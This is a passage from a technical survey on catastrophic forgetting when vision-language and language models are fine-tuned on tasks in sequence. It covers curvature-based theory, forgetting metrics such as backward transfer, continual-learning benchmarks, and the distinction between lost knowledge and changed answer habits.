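If the formula is right, a model should forget less when its old task ended in a flatter minimum, provided later training moves the weights equally far. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on small networks and digit images with shuffled pixels, using settings known to favour flat minima, such as dropout, small batches and a high learning rate that decays. The forgetting score fell from 19.37 to 1.61 when they used these settings for both tasks. It was 4.77 when they used them only for the first task and 12.45 when they used them only for the second. The settings also affect how far the weights move, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

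*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found the same pattern in language models, where the flatness of the first task's minimum accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Bell and Lawrence found the reverse in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022). They scored task orders by summing the old loss's curvature along each new task's gradient, and the orders with the highest totals had the least forgetting. Their score leaves out how far the weights move, which may explain the reversal, but the result still counts against predicting forgetting from curvature alone.

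Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a better controlled test on text-only models. They pretrained some models normally and others with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They compared models that had learned the new data equally well. Learning to write code raised a 60-million-parameter model's pretraining loss by 0.5 after normal pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. The curvature along the fine-tuning direction was also lower with SAM, as the formula requires.

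The formula was less accurate, usually overestimating the rise in pretraining loss and coming close only at small fine-tuning learning rates, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. In a 1-billion-parameter model, a short SAM phase late in pretraining reduced the drop in benchmark scores after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%. But it didn't reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music data, so flatness doesn't protect against every kind of new task.

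### What changes for pretrained abilities

Watts and colleagues could measure the pretraining loss because they had the pretraining data. Developers who fine-tune a downloaded model usually don't, so they can't compute that loss's gradient or Hessian. *MERGETUNE* (2026) faces this problem with CLIP. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark of common-sense reasoning in place of the missing data. Such a substitute can reveal forgetting, but it covers only a sample of what the model could do before fine-tuning. *PLATE* (2026) bounds worst-case forgetting by the old loss's curvature within the weight changes a method allows, but this curvature is hard to estimate reliably without old data.

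The original weights also need not be at a minimum for any particular ability. Pretraining lowers the average loss over a large mixture of data, so the loss on chart reading alone may still have a sizeable gradient. The slope term g_old·Δθ then matters again, and it can be positive or negative. If it is negative, fine-tuning on scanned documents might improve chart reading, just as some language models in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments did better on language tests after becoming VLMs. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore limits its curvature argument to abilities on which the base model is already close to a local optimum.

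Theory for VLMs often assumes the simpler case, in which the old task's gradient is zero. *Understanding Cross-Modal Contributions in Continual Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption after each task when it applies the second-order expansion to CLIP-style models. The assumption is reasonable for a fine-tuning task trained to convergence, but it is stronger for an ability that nobody trained separately.

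### How similar are the tasks?

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how task similarity affects forgetting in a linear model, which predicts a number as w·x. The model has more weights than each task needs, and one setting of w fits every task perfectly. Training on a task moves w to the nearest setting that fits that task. The first task's loss is exactly quadratic, and its gradient is zero when training on the second begins, so all the forgetting comes from curvature.

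If the input directions of two tasks meet at a single angle φ, the worst-case forgetting after one pass is:

F = ½ cos²φ sin²φ

This is zero at 0° and 90° and peaks at 0.125 at 45°. At 90°, the second task changes w only in directions that the first task's inputs never use. At 0°, the tasks use the same directions and one setting of w fits both, so learning the first has already solved the second. At angles in between, the second task still requires corrections to w, and these also change the model's outputs on the first task.

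Repeating the tasks changes the angle at which forgetting is worst. After k stages of alternating between the two tasks, the worst-case forgetting is ½(cos²φ)^(k−1) sin²φ. After five rounds, or ten stages, the worst angle is about 18°, and forgetting at that angle is only about 0.02. When the tasks are very similar, forgetting starts small but shrinks slowly.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that the effect of task similarity on forgetting depends on the model's spare capacity. They made the second task by randomly rotating a fraction α of the first task's input dimensions. When the model has far more weights than the task needs, worst-case forgetting is α²(1−α)², which peaks at α = ½. When it has just enough weights, worst-case forgetting is 2α, so less similar tasks always cause more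 forgetting. Small neural networks trained on shuffled digits showed a similar interaction between similarity and capacity. In the experiments in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting of the first task also rose steadily as a later task shared fewer classes with it.

Evidence from VLMs is thin. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a sequence of tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At each stage, the paper compared the current task's average internal features with those of earlier tasks. The distance to the most distant earlier task correlated with how much the model forgot that task (0.784). The reported p-value of 0.037 implies only about seven data points, and one stands out because the model forgot a lot about remote sensing while training on mathematics. Distance didn't explain a stage's average forgetting.

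Earlier training on many tasks may also reduce forgetting. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) found milder forgetting when they started from InstructBLIP, a VLM already tuned jointly on many tasks, than from its predecessor BLIP-2, which had not been. They suggest that InstructBLIP had already learned to follow instructions, which would leave less for each new task to change. But the two models were trained on different task sequences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

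### Straight paths between solutions

Two sets of weights are linearly mode-connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) used this idea to test whether small image networks could have avoided forgetting. It took networks trained on a first task and compared training them further on a second task alone with training them on both tasks. The first task's loss stayed low along the straight line from the original solution to the jointly trained one. The networks could therefore have reached weights that suited both tasks while keeping the first task's loss low, but training on the second task alone didn't take them along that path.

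Straight paths are less dependable in CLIP. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) blended the weights of nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, with the original weights. On a harder set of photos, some blends gained a lot of accuracy and others failed. A quadratic bowl has no hump between two points, so the failures suggest that some fine-tuned models had moved beyond the region where the quadratic formula holds.

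*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on different groups of datasets and found no such humps on the ten straight paths joining the copies to each other and to their average. This is consistent with a single shared bowl, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, because the loss can still rise steadily from one end of a path to the other. The four copies also trained in parallel from the same weights, whereas each stage of a task sequence starts where the last one ended and can drift further away.

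### Different tasks rely on different layers

The quadratic formula treats the model as one long list of weights, but tasks don't use all of its layers equally. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the length of each layer's gradient for a series of vision-language tasks. Some tasks had their largest gradients in the early layers of the vision encoder, others in the later layers of the language model. After LoRA fine-tuning, the language model's weights had changed more on some tasks and the vision encoder's on others. The paper's method, D-MoLE, uses the gradient lengths to decide which layers get new LoRA modules for each task.

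Ge and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, two different tasks must have gradients of different lengths in at least one layer. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, so the argument depends mainly on the measurements. Adila and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter text-only model. The most complex weight changes were in the early layers for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in the middle and later layers for translation, and in nearly all layers for mathematics.

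Two tasks can interfere even when their largest gradients are in different layers. Their gradients overlap little at first, but a layer's gradient on the bird task can be small because its weights already suit birds, and the bird loss may still rise steeply if training on counting changes those weights. In the two-weight example, the gradient at the minimum is zero for both x and y, yet moving x raises the loss a hundred times as much as moving y the same distance. Gradient length therefore shows which layers a new task will change most, but not which layers can change without raising the loss on an earlier task.

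*Geometry Conflict* (2026) reports a related mismatch in language models. Attention's query and key matrices made up about 86% of the places where gradients conflicted most. By a separate measure, the weight updates from successive stages fit together worst mostly in the MLP and attention's value matrices. Protecting only the matrices with the strongest gradient conflict would therefore miss most of the places where the updates clash.

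## Measuring what a model has forgotten

To find out how much a model has forgotten, researchers test it after every stage of the task sequence. They keep the scores in an accuracy matrix, where the entry a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Suppose the example model learns birds, counting and medicine in that order, with these scores:

| After training on | Birds | Counting | Medicine |
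|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 80 | | |
| Counting | 60 | 75 | |
| Medicine | 65 | 50 | 70 |

The diagonal holds each task's accuracy just after the model learned it, and the last row holds the final accuracies. In the birds column, accuracy falls 20 points during the counting stage and rises 5 during the medical stage, although neither stage included birds.

### Six averages from one matrix

Researchers usually reduce the matrix to one or two averages. With T tasks, the common ones are:

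| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy when learned | Σᵢ a(i, i) / T | (80 + 75 + 70)/3 = 75 |
| Mean final accuracy | Σⱼ a(T, j) / T | (65 + 50 + 70)/3 = 61.7 |
| Mean task accuracy | Average each column, then average the results | (68.3 + 62.5 + 70)/3 = 66.9 |
| Mean average accuracy | Average each row, then average the results | (80 + 67.5 + 61.7)/3 = 69.7 |
| Backward transfer (BWT), earlier tasks | Σⱼ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)] / (T − 1) | (−15 − 25)/2 = −20 |
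| Backward transfer (BWT), all tasks | Σⱼ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)] / T | (−15 − 25)/3 = −13.3 |

Mean task accuracy and mean average accuracy use the same six numbers but differ by almost three points here. Averaging by row gives early tasks more weight, because birds appear in all three rows and medicine in only one.

The last task has had no time to be forgotten, so it always contributes zero to BWT. Dividing by T rather than T − 1 therefore makes forgetting look milder, especially in short sequences. The version that divides by T equals the mean final accuracy minus the mean accuracy right after each task was learned, so a reader can calculate it from those two averages.

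Both conventions are in use, and a paper's formula doesn't always match its figures. *CoIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of all tasks. *MLLM-CTBench* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) defines BWT using the number of earlier tasks, but the BWT it reports for LLaVA, −15.37, is a seventh of the sum of the six individual losses, −107.58. Dividing by the six earlier tasks would give −17.93. When comparing BWT across papers, it is safer to recompute it from the scores for single tasks where possible.

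BWT also doesn't measure how much the model learned in the first place. A model that learns nothing has a BWT of zero, and one that learns a task poorly at first can have a positive BWT if it improves later. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, MiniGPT-v2 had a BWT of +6.0. Its accuracy on science questions was 32.2% before any training, 28.8% just after training on them, and 44.4% by the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had too little training at each stage.

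Luo, Wang and colleagues (*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, 2026) avoid this problem by reporting the mean accuracy on tasks when they were learned alongside the mean final accuracy. They also plot a running total of forgetting, which adds up the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks at each stage. In the example, the average change is −20 at the counting stage and −10 at the medical stage (the average of +5 and −25), so the total is −30. The total tends to grow with the number of stages, so it is only useful for comparing methods on the same sequence of tasks.

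### Tracking pretrained abilities

None of these averages covers what the model could do before the sequence began. For CLIP, researchers can test this on tasks the model has not reached yet. The usual protocol, MTIL, comes from ZSCL, a 2023 method for fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset after another. MTIL uses eleven image-classification datasets and fills in the part of the accuracy matrix above the diagonal. Suppose cars are the third task, and CLIP classifies 60% of them correctly before any fine-tuning, 58% after the first task and 50% after the second. The Transfer score for cars is the average of the last two, 54%, and comparing it with the original 60% shows how much zero-shot ability CLIP has lost. This method can't measure the loss caused by training on the last dataset, because no later datasets remain to test.

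Researchers normally measure forgetting in generative VLMs with a held-out suite of benchmarks. Luo and colleagues' suite gives eleven scores, covering mathematics, documents, charts, counting and hallucinated objects. After they fully fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on five tasks with supervised training, its average score fell from 59.5 to 44.9. Its score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, fell from 51.2 to 24.8, but its score on the hallucination test POPE fell by only 2.6 points.

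A held-out benchmark can still resemble one of the training tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 50.8 to 55.3 after training on a sequence of tasks that included geometry, while its MMMU-Pro score fell from 56.7 to 27.2. The MathVista gain may reflect the geometry training, and it raises an average meant to measure what the model has kept.

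When researchers run the suite also matters. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Janus-Pro on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, throughout a sequence of seven tasks. The model started at 84.8%, fell to 17.5% after training on image captions, and later recovered to within 0.6% of its peak. Testing only at the end would have missed the collapse. On MMMU, the same model went from 32.2% before training to 15.7% at the end, so a suite with only one of the two benchmarks would have been misleading.

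### What exact-match scoring misses

Most of these scores depend on comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA had to name a colony on a map by choosing a letter. The right choice was B, New Hampshire, but the model wrote "New Hampshire". Exact matching gives this zero, the same score as naming the wrong colony. It also gives no credit for "car" when the reference is "pickup".

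Chen and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade the content of each answer and ignore its form. LLaVA's BWT was −32.6 by exact matching, −10.9 by the second model's grades (on a scale of 0 to 100), and −8.1 by the grades people gave a sample of the answers.

However, the judge graded some answers too high. MiniGPT-v2 never scored above zero at marking the position of an object in an image, but the judge gave its answers grades between 80 and 94. The judge was a text-only model and couldn't check a position against the image, so its grades are weak evidence of how much of that skill a model has kept.

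Guo and colleagues also graded the reasoning that models write before their answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to score it for logic, domain knowledge and, where there was an image, faithfulness to the image. On 630 questions with human grades, the rank correlation between the VLM's scores and the human grades was 0.73 to 0.78, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 between human graders. Reasoning appeared to deteriorate less than final answers. LLaVA's BWT was −6.5 for reasoning and −15.4 for final answers, and Qwen2.5-VL's was −3.7 and −6.4.

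A point on the judge's scale may not be equivalent to a point of accuracy, though. In one run, LLaVA answered 28% of the art questions correctly, but its reasoning on them scored 64 out of 100. If weak reasoning still gets a middling grade, the grade has less room to fall, and part of the gap in BWT could come from the scale.

Exact matching can also make a moderate decline look like a collapse when an answer has several parts. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, the model must find the shortest path through a map, and a path counts only if every step is right. If errors at each step are independent, a model that gets 96% of steps right will complete an eight-step path 72% of the time. A model that gets 70% of steps right will complete it only 6% of the time.

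### The main benchmarks

The earliest benchmark for generative VLMs, EMT (2023), covered only image classification, as Chen and colleagues point out. Later benchmarks use a wider range of tasks. *MLLM-CL* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has two separate sequences, one of subject areas and one of abilities.

| Benchmark | Tasks in their main order | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CoIN | Science questions, text in photos, ImageNet classification, visual reasoning, blind people's photos, locating objects, general questions, book covers | LLaVA, Qwen-VL, MiniGPT-v2 |
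| MLLM-CTBench | Written maths, art, maths with images, economics, medicine, text in images, science | LLaVA-1.5 (7B), Qwen2.5-VL (3B) |
| MLLM-CL, domains | Remote sensing, medicine, driving, science, finance | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) |
| MLLM-CL, abilities | Text in images, maths and logic, visual perception, using screens | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) |
| MRCL | Medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles, financial charts | Qwen3-VL (2B, 4B, 8B) |

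CoIN tunes the models with LoRA on ten public datasets. Zhao and colleagues object that some of those datasets were already part of the models' earlier fine-tuning, so those tasks were not new to the models. They also point out that CoIN takes its training and test questions from the same datasets, while a deployed model will encounter images and instructions from elsewhere.

In their domain sequence, the training and test data still come from the same sources, with 23,000 to 60,000 training examples per domain. In the ability sequence, they come from different sources. For example, the model trains to read text on 128,100 examples from a collection called Monkey and is tested on the benchmark OCRBench.

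This separation can show what kind of forgetting occurred. LLaVA scored 31.1% on OCRBench before any training and exactly the same after LoRA training on the Monkey examples. By the end of the sequence, its score had fallen to 10.8%. Since the Monkey stage had produced no gain on the test, the model lost an ability it had before the sequence began, but BWT would count all 20 points as forgetting of the text-reading task.

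MLLM-CTBench contains about 70,000 examples from 16 public datasets, chosen for questions that need several steps of reasoning. The training answers include step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4. Guo and colleagues chose areas where current models were still weak, to leave room for both learning and forgetting.

### Have the models seen the tests before?

Luo and colleagues built MRCL because they suspect that older datasets understate forgetting. Earlier work they cite tested Qwen2.5-VL on datasets released two to seven years before the model. If the pretraining data included that material, the skill may be well established before the training sequence starts and survive later training more easily.

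All five MRCL datasets date from May to October 2025. The medical questions come from open-access books, and the financial ones require reading values off charts. In three tasks, the test differs from the training set by design. The navigation test includes paths of 11 to 15 steps, while the training paths have at most 10. Part of the geometry test combines types of difficulty that appear only separately in the training questions. For puzzles, the model trains on one jigsaw dataset and is tested on another.

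To check how familiar the answers are, Luo and colleagues gave a frozen Qwen3-VL-4B each question and measured how likely it found the correct answer. The measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, is the training loss on the answer divided by its number of tokens, L:

NLL = −(1/L) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each token's probability is calculated given the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Dividing by the answer's length L keeps the NLL from rising just because an answer is long. The MRCL answers generally had a higher NLL than those in the older collection, meaning the model assigned them lower probabilities.

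High values are decent evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answers. They are weaker evidence of whether it had seen similar images or questions, because a model also gives low probability to the right answer when the problem is too hard for it. The release dates don't settle this either, because three of the datasets came out by August 2025, a few months before the Qwen3-VL technical report.

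MRCL might also show more forgetting for a simpler reason: Luo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the model did badly before training, so it could gain a lot and then lose a lot. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Janus-Pro, which gained 1.6 points on one task and later lost 0.1, but gained 45.8 points on another and later lost 17.3. To separate the effect of prior exposure from that of larger gains, researchers would need to compare old and new datasets on which the model improves by the same amount.

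Even so, MRCL supports the narrower claim that mild forgetting on old datasets doesn't guarantee mild forgetting on new ones. Luo and colleagues found substantial forgetting on MRCL with both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

### Large losses inside an average

The full matrix for Qwen3-VL-4B on MRCL, after supervised fine-tuning, shows how much an average can conceal:

| After training on | Medicine | Navigation | Geometry | Puzzles | Finance |
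|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 74.2 | | | | |
| Navigation | 72.5 | 72.8 | | | |
| Geometry | 69.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | | |
| Puzzles | 43.0 | 14.9 | 33.2 | 85.5 | |
| Finance | 52.1 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 71.8 | 34.6 |

Mean accuracy falls from 62.8% just after each task is learned to 40.3% at the end, a BWT of −22.5 over all tasks or −28.1 over the earlier ones. These averages don't show how unevenly the loss is distributed. Navigation fell from 72.8% to 5.7%, close to the 3.3% the model scored before training, and accounts for 60% of the total loss, while geometry lost only 9.4 points. The path calculation suggests that the model may have kept more of its navigation skill than 5.7% implies, but what remains is of little use to someone who needs complete routes.

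It is useful to add a row for the model's scores before fine-tuning, because BWT compares final accuracy only with accuracy just after each task was learned. On finance, the model scored 41.6% before fine-tuning and 34.6% just after training on that task. On medicine, it scored 57.4% before fine-tuning and 52.1% at the end, a decline that BWT can't show.

Small changes in accuracy are less reliable on smaller tests. The puzzle test has about 400 questions, so an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone.

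### Task order and the missing joint model

Task order changes which tasks a model forgets. Guo and colleagues ran their seven tasks in one order and then in reverse. LLaVA's overall BWT barely changed, from −15.4 to −16.6, but its loss on art questions grew from 17.0 to 24.4 points. Testing two orders is better than testing one, but it still covers only a tiny fraction of the 5,040 possible orders.

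Chen and colleagues also tried two task orders, and which one looked better depended on the measure. LLaVA had a better BWT in alphabetical order than in random order (−25.9 versus −32.6) and a higher mean final accuracy (36.3% versus 28.7%). The researchers still judged the random order better overall because its mean average accuracy was higher (33.0 versus 31.1). That measure includes the earlier stages, when LLaVA did poorly in alphabetical order on locating objects and classifying ImageNet photos.

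Comparison with a jointly trained model helps separate forgetting from the difficulty of fitting all the tasks into one model. In MLLM-CTBench, LLaVA averaged 52.3% when Guo and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, 50.5% after joint training, and 35.6% after sequential training. Training in sequence therefore accounts for 14.9 of the 16.7 points lost, and sharing one set of weights accounts for the other 1.8. Readers can't make this comparison from the main results for MRCL and MLLM-CL, which include no jointly trained model.

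A joint model is only a useful reference if its training went well. In CoIN, Qwen-VL averaged 41.9% after joint training and 41.2% after sequential training. This small gap understates the forgetting, since the sequential model's BWT was −16.9. The joint training probably went poorly for ImageNet and locating objects, where the joint model scored only 17.1% and 6.8%. The sequential model reached 53.7% and 63.1% on these tasks just after learning them.

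### Models that also generate images

A model that both understands and generates images can lose abilities in either task. Wang and colleagues compared four such models. Chameleon and OmniDiffusion use the same weights for both tasks, Janus-Pro has separate image encoders in front of a shared language model, and BAGEL has separate feed-forward networks for understanding and generation.

To test understanding, they trained each model with LoRA on six question-answering tasks and one captioning task. BWT was −4.7 points for BAGEL, −7.2 for OmniDiffusion, −10.1 for Janus-Pro and −10.4 for Chameleon. BAGEL's separate networks may explain its lead, but it also had less to learn and less to forget, because it already answered 59.6% of the questions correctly before training, compared with 25.6% for Chameleon.

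For image generation, each model learned 19 particular subjects one after another, using 6 to 10 pictures of each. After every stage, Wang and colleagues asked for images of the first subject and used a scoring model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well they matched the description. By the end, BAGEL's score had fallen from 0.81 to 0.09 and Chameleon's from 0.46 to 0.06. All four models' scores fell by between 84% and 90%.

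These percentages overstate the contrast with the understanding tasks because they are relative losses for the oldest of 19 subjects, while BWT is an average in points over a sequence of seven tasks. Each subject also had only a handful of pictures, whereas the understanding tasks had large training sets. Still, a fall from 0.81 to 0.09 is a near-total loss, and BAGEL's separate networks did not help because every new subject changed the same generation weights.

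Other measures of the same images fell less. The visual quality score for BAGEL's images dropped from 0.86 to 0.49, so they often still looked plausible while showing the wrong subject. Chameleon's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only from 0.21 to 0.18, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that little had changed.

Understanding and generation also affected each other when they shared weights. Learning new subjects lowered Chameleon's accuracy on understanding tasks by 3.6 points on average but left BAGEL's unchanged. In the other direction, training on understanding barely affected ordinary image generation in Janus-Pro and BAGEL.

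### Behaviours that benchmarks skip

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful, for example by refusing reasonable requests or losing track of a conversation. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, built a test suite for such changes in text-only models. It adapts 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups:

- CAN covers what the model can do with ideal prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
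- WILL covers what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and at what length.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using tools and remembering earlier turns.

Thede and colleagues report each result as a percentage change from the original model and call a fall of more than 20% catastrophic. They tested seven models with up to 80 billion parameters after further training on legal or medical data. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's performance across languages fell by 16.4%, although the model looked stable by the usual measures, gaining 0.4% on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% on a test of instruction following.

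Some default behaviors changed much more. After supervised training on legal data, the Gemma models' tendency to attempt requests with missing information fell by 54.9%, and the length and detail of their answers fell by 39.3%. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Whether these changes count as forgetting depends on the use. A lawyer might welcome shorter answers and a model that doesn't guess, and Thede and colleagues accept that some changes are trade-offs rather than damage.

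VLMs may well change in similar ways, but the benchmarks above would rarely detect these changes. Luo and colleagues' held-out suite is one of the broader ones, but it scores answers only for correctness. A model could give curt answers, refuse more often or lose track of a conversation without any change in its average score.

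## Lost knowledge and changed answer habits

A model that starts getting a question wrong may have lost the knowledge it needs, or it may still have the knowledge but have learned an answer habit that gets in the way. The accuracy matrix contains the same zero in both cases. The difference matters to developers because a bad habit may be easy to correct, while lost knowledge has to be taught again.

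*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) is an early report of such habits in LLaVA models fine-tuned on one image-classification dataset at a time. The models improved on that dataset and got worse on others, and some of their wrong answers did not address the question but contained text related to the fine-tuning data.

### Wrong format or wrong content

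*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) divides forgetting into two kinds. In superficial forgetting, the model answers in the wrong format. For example, a model later trained to locate objects answers a multiple-choice science question with a bounding box (the coordinates of a rectangle in the image) instead of the letter of an option. In essential forgetting, the model replies with a letter, but the wrong one.

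If a model responds with a bounding box, we can't tell whether it still knows the answer. Superficial forgetting can therefore hide a real loss of knowledge, and Chen, Cong and colleagues don't assume that the knowledge is intact.

After full fine-tuning on CoIN's eight tasks in order, LLaVA-1.5 got only 2.95% of the science questions right by exact matching, far below what guessing letters would score. A language model that graded the content of the same answers gave them 73.5 out of 100. When the training data included more varied answer formats, exact-match accuracy was 74.5%, so almost all of the apparent loss on this task came from answer format.

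This LLaVA had not yet gone through general instruction tuning, which probably made it more likely to mix up formats than the models people normally download. A comparison by He and colleagues of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP suggests the same.

The SEFE method has one remedy for each kind of forgetting. The first, answer style diversification, rewrites 20% of each task's examples in five formats: yes/no questions, multiple choice, short answers, brief explanations and detailed explanations. A larger VLM does most of the rewriting. To make a yes/no question, for example, it adds a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is correct. Half of the proposed answers are plausible but false.

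The second remedy, RegLoRA, penalises changes to selected weights. After each task, it multiplies out LoRA's BA to get the full change to each weight matrix, then marks the 2% of entries that changed most. During later tasks it adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ Σ |ΔW_new|

The sum runs over the marked entries, ΔW_new is the change made by the new task's LoRA, and λ sets the strength. Chen, Cong and colleagues assume that the largest changes hold most of what the model learned from a task, since the top 1% of entries were on average 580 times as large as the bottom 1%.

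| Training on CoIN | Final accuracy, exact match | BWT, exact match | Final score, content graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 41.6 | −28.6 | 61.8 |
| LoRA with varied answer formats | 47.9 | −20.3 | 69.6 |
| RegLoRA with varied answer formats | 58.6 | −10.5 | 73.3 |

The first gain, 6.3 points, and the second, 10.7 points, can't simply be read as the superficial and essential parts of the forgetting. When the language model grades content, the gains are 7.8 and 3.7 points, so the gain from varied formats is then the larger one. Varying the formats may also protect some knowledge, because it makes the tasks more alike, so each new one changes the weights less.

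It is also unclear how much of the gain from RegLoRA is retained knowledge. Nearly three quarters of it comes from two tasks, ImageNet classification (39.3% to 83.1%) and questions about book covers (47.8% to 66.3%). Book covers were the last task in the sequence, so the model had no chance to forget them. On ImageNet, the model without RegLoRA scored 72.4 when the language model graded the content of its answers, so many of its wrong labels were probably close to the right ones.

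Much of the method's benefit seems to come from keeping the new changes small rather than from singling out 2% of the entries. A penalty on every entry reached 54.7%, nearly two thirds of the method's gain.

### How counting spills into captions

Zhu and colleagues looked for a changed habit in the model's output probabilities. They trained LLaVA-OneVision on counting and had it caption 100 ordinary pictures at various points in the training. At each position in a caption, they took the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "two". They then averaged over the L positions in each caption, and over the captions:

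number bias = average over captions of (1/L) Σⱼ max p(number token | image, caption so far)

Most captions need few or no numbers, so a high value suggests that the counting task is influencing unrelated answers. When the team trained the whole language model, the bias rose steeply as scores on the held-out suite fell. Across training methods and checkpoints, the rank correlation between the bias and the held-out loss was 0.84.

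The captions show the same thing. Before the counting training, the model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." After the team trained its MLP layers on counting, it wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." The model could still recognise the boots and their colours, but it answered a request for a description with a count.

The correlation is weak evidence that the bias causes the loss, because both tend to grow as training continues and checkpoints from one run aren't independent. Distillation and training only certain weights both limited the bias and preserved the held-out scores, which is some further evidence for a causal link. However, both methods also limit many other changes to the model.

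The scores often came back. These are the results for the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, with two of the eight held-out benchmarks shown separately:

| After training on | Held-out average | ScienceQA | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 76.4 | 95.9 | 61.8 |
| Birds | 76.5 | 95.0 | 60.6 |
| Counting | 62.7 | 76.0 | 59.6 |
| Medicine | 73.9 | 94.6 | 58.9 |
| Text in images | 74.1 | 93.5 | 59.0 |
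| Clocks | 65.5 | 87.9 | 53.9 |

Training on medical images recovered about four fifths of the average performance lost after training on counting. A model can't relearn school science from pathology slides, so most of the ScienceQA knowledge must have survived the counting stage in some form. In a separate run through the first three tasks, the number bias also rose after counting training and fell after medical training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the recovery is incomplete because medical training introduces biases of its own, but they didn't measure those biases.

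MMStar, a broad test of visual reasoning, by contrast barely dropped after training on counting and did not recover afterwards, so a number bias doesn't explain its decline. The recovery in the average didn't last, because training on clocks, where the answers are again numbers, lowered the average by 8.6 points. Clocks were the last task in the sequence, so it isn't known whether training on another task would have restored those points.

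The largest recovery was in LLaVA-NeXT with only the vision encoder and projector trained. The held-out average fell from 59.8 to 2.3 after training on birds and counting, then rose to 44.7 after medicine and 55.0 after text reading. The ScienceQA score fell from 73.2% to zero, then recovered to 64.0%. The language model stayed frozen throughout, so any scientific knowledge stored in its weights was intact even when the score was zero.

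This case also complicates the explanation from Zhu and colleagues, who trace most of the output shift in LLaVA-OneVision to the language model's MLP layers. Here, the altered visual tokens were enough to disrupt the answers, and scores collapsed even though those layers had not changed.

### Choosing the object's name

A habit can also produce wrong answers in the right format. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to identify objects in ImageNet photos by choosing from four names. They then tested it on ImageWikiQA, whose questions cover other facts about ImageNet objects, such as where an animal lives. Accuracy fell from 53.25% to 42.95%.

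To test whether the model still tended to name the object, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the object's name. A question about a bird's habitat might then have three habitats and the bird's name as its options.

| Model | Original options | With the object's name as a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.25% | 42.05% |
| After fine-tuning | 42.95% | 5.55% |

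The model was already prone to choosing the name, a wrong answer, before fine-tuning. Afterwards it chose the name much more often, because it was still answering the question from its training instead of the new one. Its accuracy was far below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Under the SEFE definitions, this would count as essential forgetting because the model gives a letter as asked but the letter is wrong. Yet the error comes largely from a habit, so the format of an answer does not reliably show whether the model still has the knowledge.

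The test doesn't explain the original 10-point loss. The object's name was not among the options there, so the model can't have been choosing it. It may have picked whichever option was most closely associated with the name, or it may have lost some knowledge about the objects. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting on the naming task, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

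Their main table and text also appear to contradict each other on new questions about familiar images. After the language model was trained at a low learning rate, the table shows a change of +1.06 points, but the text gives −10.40 points for what looks like the same setting. Another table shows that the same training raised accuracy on the familiar naming question with new kinds of images from 86.80% to 87.87%, a gain of 1.07 points. The +1.06 almost certainly belongs to that test, which would mean the column in the main table is mislabeled.

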